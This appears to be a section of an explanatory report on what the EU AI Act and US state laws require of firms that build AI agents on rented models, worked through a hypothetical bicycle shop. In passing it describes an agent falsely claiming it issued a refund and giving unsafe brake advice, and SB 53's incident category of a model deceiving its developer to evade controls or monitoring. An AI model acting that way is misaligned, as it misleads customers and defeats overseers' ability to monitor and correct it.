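The hospital audits suggest a better way to measure what deployers notice. Researchers could read a random sample of conversations from, say, 50 firms that rent models, identify the failures, and then check which ones the staff had noticed and which had reached the provider. The firms would have to share their logs, and would be more likely to agree if the researchers promised to remove the firms' names.

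## What the law asks of deployers

Researchers would depend less on firms' goodwill if the law required firms to look for model failures and report them. The EU's AI Act requires this of some firms, but not of a bicycle shop that uses an AI agent to answer customers.

### Provider, deployer or both

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The model the shop rents, which the Act calls a general-purpose AI model, therefore has one provider, and the agent the shop built around it has another.

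The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers* defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

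The shop's programmers wrote the agent's instructions and the software around the model, and customers see the agent on the shop's website under its name. The law firm CMS discusses almost the same case in *General-purpose AI models*. It says that a company that builds a general-purpose model into a customer-facing chatbot and offers it under its own brand is the provider of that AI system. The shop is also a deployer, because it uses the agent in its own business. If the shop had subscribed to another firm's finished chatbot, it would normally be only a deployer.

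Modest fine-tuning wouldn't usually make the shop the provider of a new model. CMS mentions an indicative threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original model, far more than a shop would use to fine-tune it on old chats.

The legal terms are an awkward fit for firms like this. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, separates "integrators", who build products on a model, from deployers, who use those products. The think tank CERRE notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) that real supply chains are often far more complex than the Act's roles.

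### What the shop must do now

A firm's duties also depend on the system's level of risk. The Act's strictest requirements, apart from outright bans, apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for certain uses in eight areas, such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, as well as some AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to EU governments, gives customer-service chatbots as an example of systems that are not high-risk.

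That leaves the shop with two main duties. It must make sure customers know they are talking to an AI, and it must support its staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge they need to make informed decisions about AI. Neither duty requires the shop to keep a log, test the agent or report a failure.

The AI literacy duty has weakened. Article 4 of the Act originally required firms to take measures to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. The Commission proposed removing this binding duty because firms could be fined for breaching a vaguely worded requirement. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for amendments that kept a duty on providers, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

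The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, includes a compromise on AI literacy. It requires both providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They must consider their staff's knowledge and how the system will be used, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy.

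The shop could probably comply by giving its employee a short course on how the agent works and where it tends to fail. The law doesn't require anyone to check afterwards whether she can recognise a false 60-day promise.

### When the system is high-risk

Suppose that in January 2028 the shop buys a newly released AI tool that ranks applicants for a mechanic's job. Employment is one of the eight areas, so the tool would normally be high-risk. The firm that sells it is the provider, and the shop is the deployer.

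Article 14 requires the provider to design the tool so that people can effectively oversee it. As *EU AI Act human oversight* explains, the article lists five things an overseer must be able to do:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore or override the output
- intervene or stop the system

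The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the shop's own duties. The shop must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the tool based on the provider's instructions and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the national authority, and stop using the tool.

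Deployers also have to report serious incidents. The Act's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, but not near misses.

Suppose the shop's employee notices that the tool gives low ranks to applicants who took parental leave, most of them women. If this breaks EU discrimination law, it is a serious incident, and the shop must immediately inform first the provider and then the authority. The provider must also report to the authority as soon as it establishes that the tool caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than the deadlines in Article 73.

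| Incident | Time limit | If the provider learns of it on March 1, 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of people's rights under EU law | 2 days | March 3 |
| Death | 10 days | March 11 |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days | March 16 |

The European Commission's *Article 73* allows the provider to send an incomplete report first and add to it later. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

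If the shop had built the hiring tool itself on a rented model, it would be the provider, and its four programmers would have to design the oversight and file the report. A firm that buys a high-risk system can also become the provider if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain* explains.

The time limits all start when someone becomes aware of the incident. If nobody at the shop notices the pattern in the rankings and nobody else tells the provider about it, no time limit starts.

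### What model providers owe the firms downstream

As the provider of a system, the shop is entitled to documentation from the company that trained its model. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires this documentation to give firms that integrate the model a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations, while protecting trade secrets. The article would not name a shop that only subscribed to a finished chatbot as a recipient. Most openly released models are exempt, unless the Act classes them as posing systemic risk, a category for the most capable models.

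The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of a model provider's documentation, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date, number of parameters, maximum input and output size, and, where applicable, the type and origin of its training data. A shop using the model might learn that the data included Dutch websites, but the provider doesn't have to say how many.

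The list doesn't include known failures, past incidents or notice of changes to the model. The provider must keep the documentation up to date, but a deployer still might not learn of a change until its agent starts giving different answers.

The Digital Omnibus added a more useful duty to Article 25, though it covers few firms. If a firm turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell the firm about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

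A firm that builds a high-risk system on a rented model must also have a written agreement with the model's supplier covering the information and technical access the firm needs. The amended article now explicitly mentions AI models. The bicycle shop's customer-service agent is not high-risk, so neither rule helps the shop find out why the agent promises 60 days.

### New dates and unfinished guidance

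Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of the high-risk rules the most consequential change. The table shows the legal position in December 2026, based on the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the amended text.

| Duty | Who has it | Date | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | Since February 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Weaker duty |
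| Model documentation (Article 53) | Providers of general-purpose models | Since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | None |
| Telling people they are talking to an AI (Article 50) | Providers of chatbots | Since August 2, 2026 | None |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | Later dates |
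| Competent overseers, monitoring and logs (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same two dates | Later dates |
| Reports of serious incidents (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | In practice, the same two dates | Later effect; some reports go to a different authority |

Before the Omnibus, the duties for high-risk systems would have started on August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products.

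Article 73 came into force on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, because the Omnibus did not directly postpone it. But the Commission's presentation points out that no system counts as high-risk until the rules defining that category apply. Until then, nobody has an incident to report under Article 73.

A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. It isn't clear whether a model provider's unannounced update would count as such a change, and the firm using the model might not notice the update.

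The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If the same company developed both the model and the high-risk system, it will generally report to the Commission's AI Office. A company that built a high-risk system on another company's model would normally report to its national authority. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of serious incidents, so the Commission could connect failures from different countries if the reports identify the model.

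The European Commission's guidance on serious incidents still appears to be a draft as of December 2026. The Act required the guidance by August 2, 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on September 26, 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists the guidance as a draft in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which already gives the new dates.

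According to Latvijas Banka, the draft covers how to judge whether an AI system caused an incident and when a provider counts as having become aware of it. Firms need to know both to determine when a report is due.

### American laws for the largest developers

The main US state laws on AI safety apply to companies that train the most advanced models. Under California's SB 53, these companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

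Sidhu and colleagues quote the law's four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights or their theft or alteration; harm from a catastrophic risk; and death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Such deception can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt, whereas a near miss does not count under the EU definition.

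SB 53 doesn't require a report if the bicycle shop's agent falsely says it has issued a refund. The agent deceives the shop and its customer, not the model's developer, and the lie has nothing to do with a catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have 72 hours to report an incident. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. None of the three laws requires the bicycle shop to report what its agent does.

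### A failure nobody has to report

Suppose the employee who reads the shop's log finds that the agent has told 12 customers their badly worn brake pads will last through a cycling holiday in the Alps. She calls all 12, and they replace the pads before anyone gets hurt. Other shops rent the same model, and their agents may be giving the same advice.

The EU's rules for high-risk systems don't apply to the shop's agent, because it only provides customer service. Even if they did, the agent's bad advice about brakes would not be a serious incident, because nobody was harmed, though the shop might have to warn the provider and the authority about the risk. The American laws don't apply either, because the shop did not train the model and the bad advice is not a catastrophic risk. The shop can fix its agent without telling anyone else, or report the failure through a voluntary channel.

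Even if a customer had crashed and broken a leg, these laws would not require the shop to report the failure. The company that trained the model might have to report it, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. But that company would have to learn of the crash first, and the Act doesn't require the shop to tell it. Product-safety or liability law might give the shop other duties after an injury.

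### Does a duty to oversee create the ability?

The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* resolved 28% of silent defects in their first round, which is some evidence that human oversight works. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, therefore goes too far in arguing that the Act depends on oversight to reduce risks although no evidence shows that it works. But it would be equally wrong to assume that a firm's overseer catches most failures. The Act sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't require any test of how many failures overseers catch. American reactor operators, by contrast, have to take an operating test every year.

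Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but the training that Skitka and colleagues tested didn't help people notice what an automated aid had missed. A firm could therefore train its overseers to be aware of the bias, and they could still miss most silent failures.

*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) objected that the draft law put little emphasis on what overseers were responsible for. The objection applies less to the final Act, which specifies the five abilities in Article 14 and the deployer's duties in Article 26.

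Firms may still end up proving only that someone approved a decision. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a Commission discussion site, gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI's confident recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may be unable to show what the clinician saw and which version of the model produced the recommendation. Good records would show both, but they wouldn't show how many wrong recommendations the clinician had accepted.

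Defenders of the Act can reply that few firms would pay to develop these skills without a legal duty. In its draft guidance on incidents, the European Commission (2025) argues that the reporting duty makes providers, and to some extent users, take responsibility for whether their systems work properly. The duty to provide oversight has already led to practical advice, such as *Human oversight guideline*, a guide of more than 30 pages on Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA. In *EU AI Act* (2026), the training platform AI Campus welcomed the decision to keep the literacy duty.

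Denmark's air traffic controllers filed far more reports once reporting became compulsory, but they were also promised protection from punishment, and Article 73 contains no such promise.

Reporting duties can reward poor detection. Suppose two employers use the same hiring tool and each has ten serious incidents in a year. One notices nine and the other three. The second employer files fewer reports and has less to explain, so an authority that judged employers by how many reports they filed would think it was safer.

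The incentive argument is therefore convincing only if authorities check whether staff can catch errors. A firm that expects an inspector to ask for a training certificate will probably get its staff certified, but it has little reason to measure how many errors they catch. It could measure this by planting known errors among real cases, and the Commission may be able to encourage that without a new law. The Omnibus requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, in which it could explain that a firm should test its overseers to show they have the "necessary competence". The bicycle shop still wouldn't have to test the employee who reads its customer-service log, because Article 26 covers only high-risk systems.
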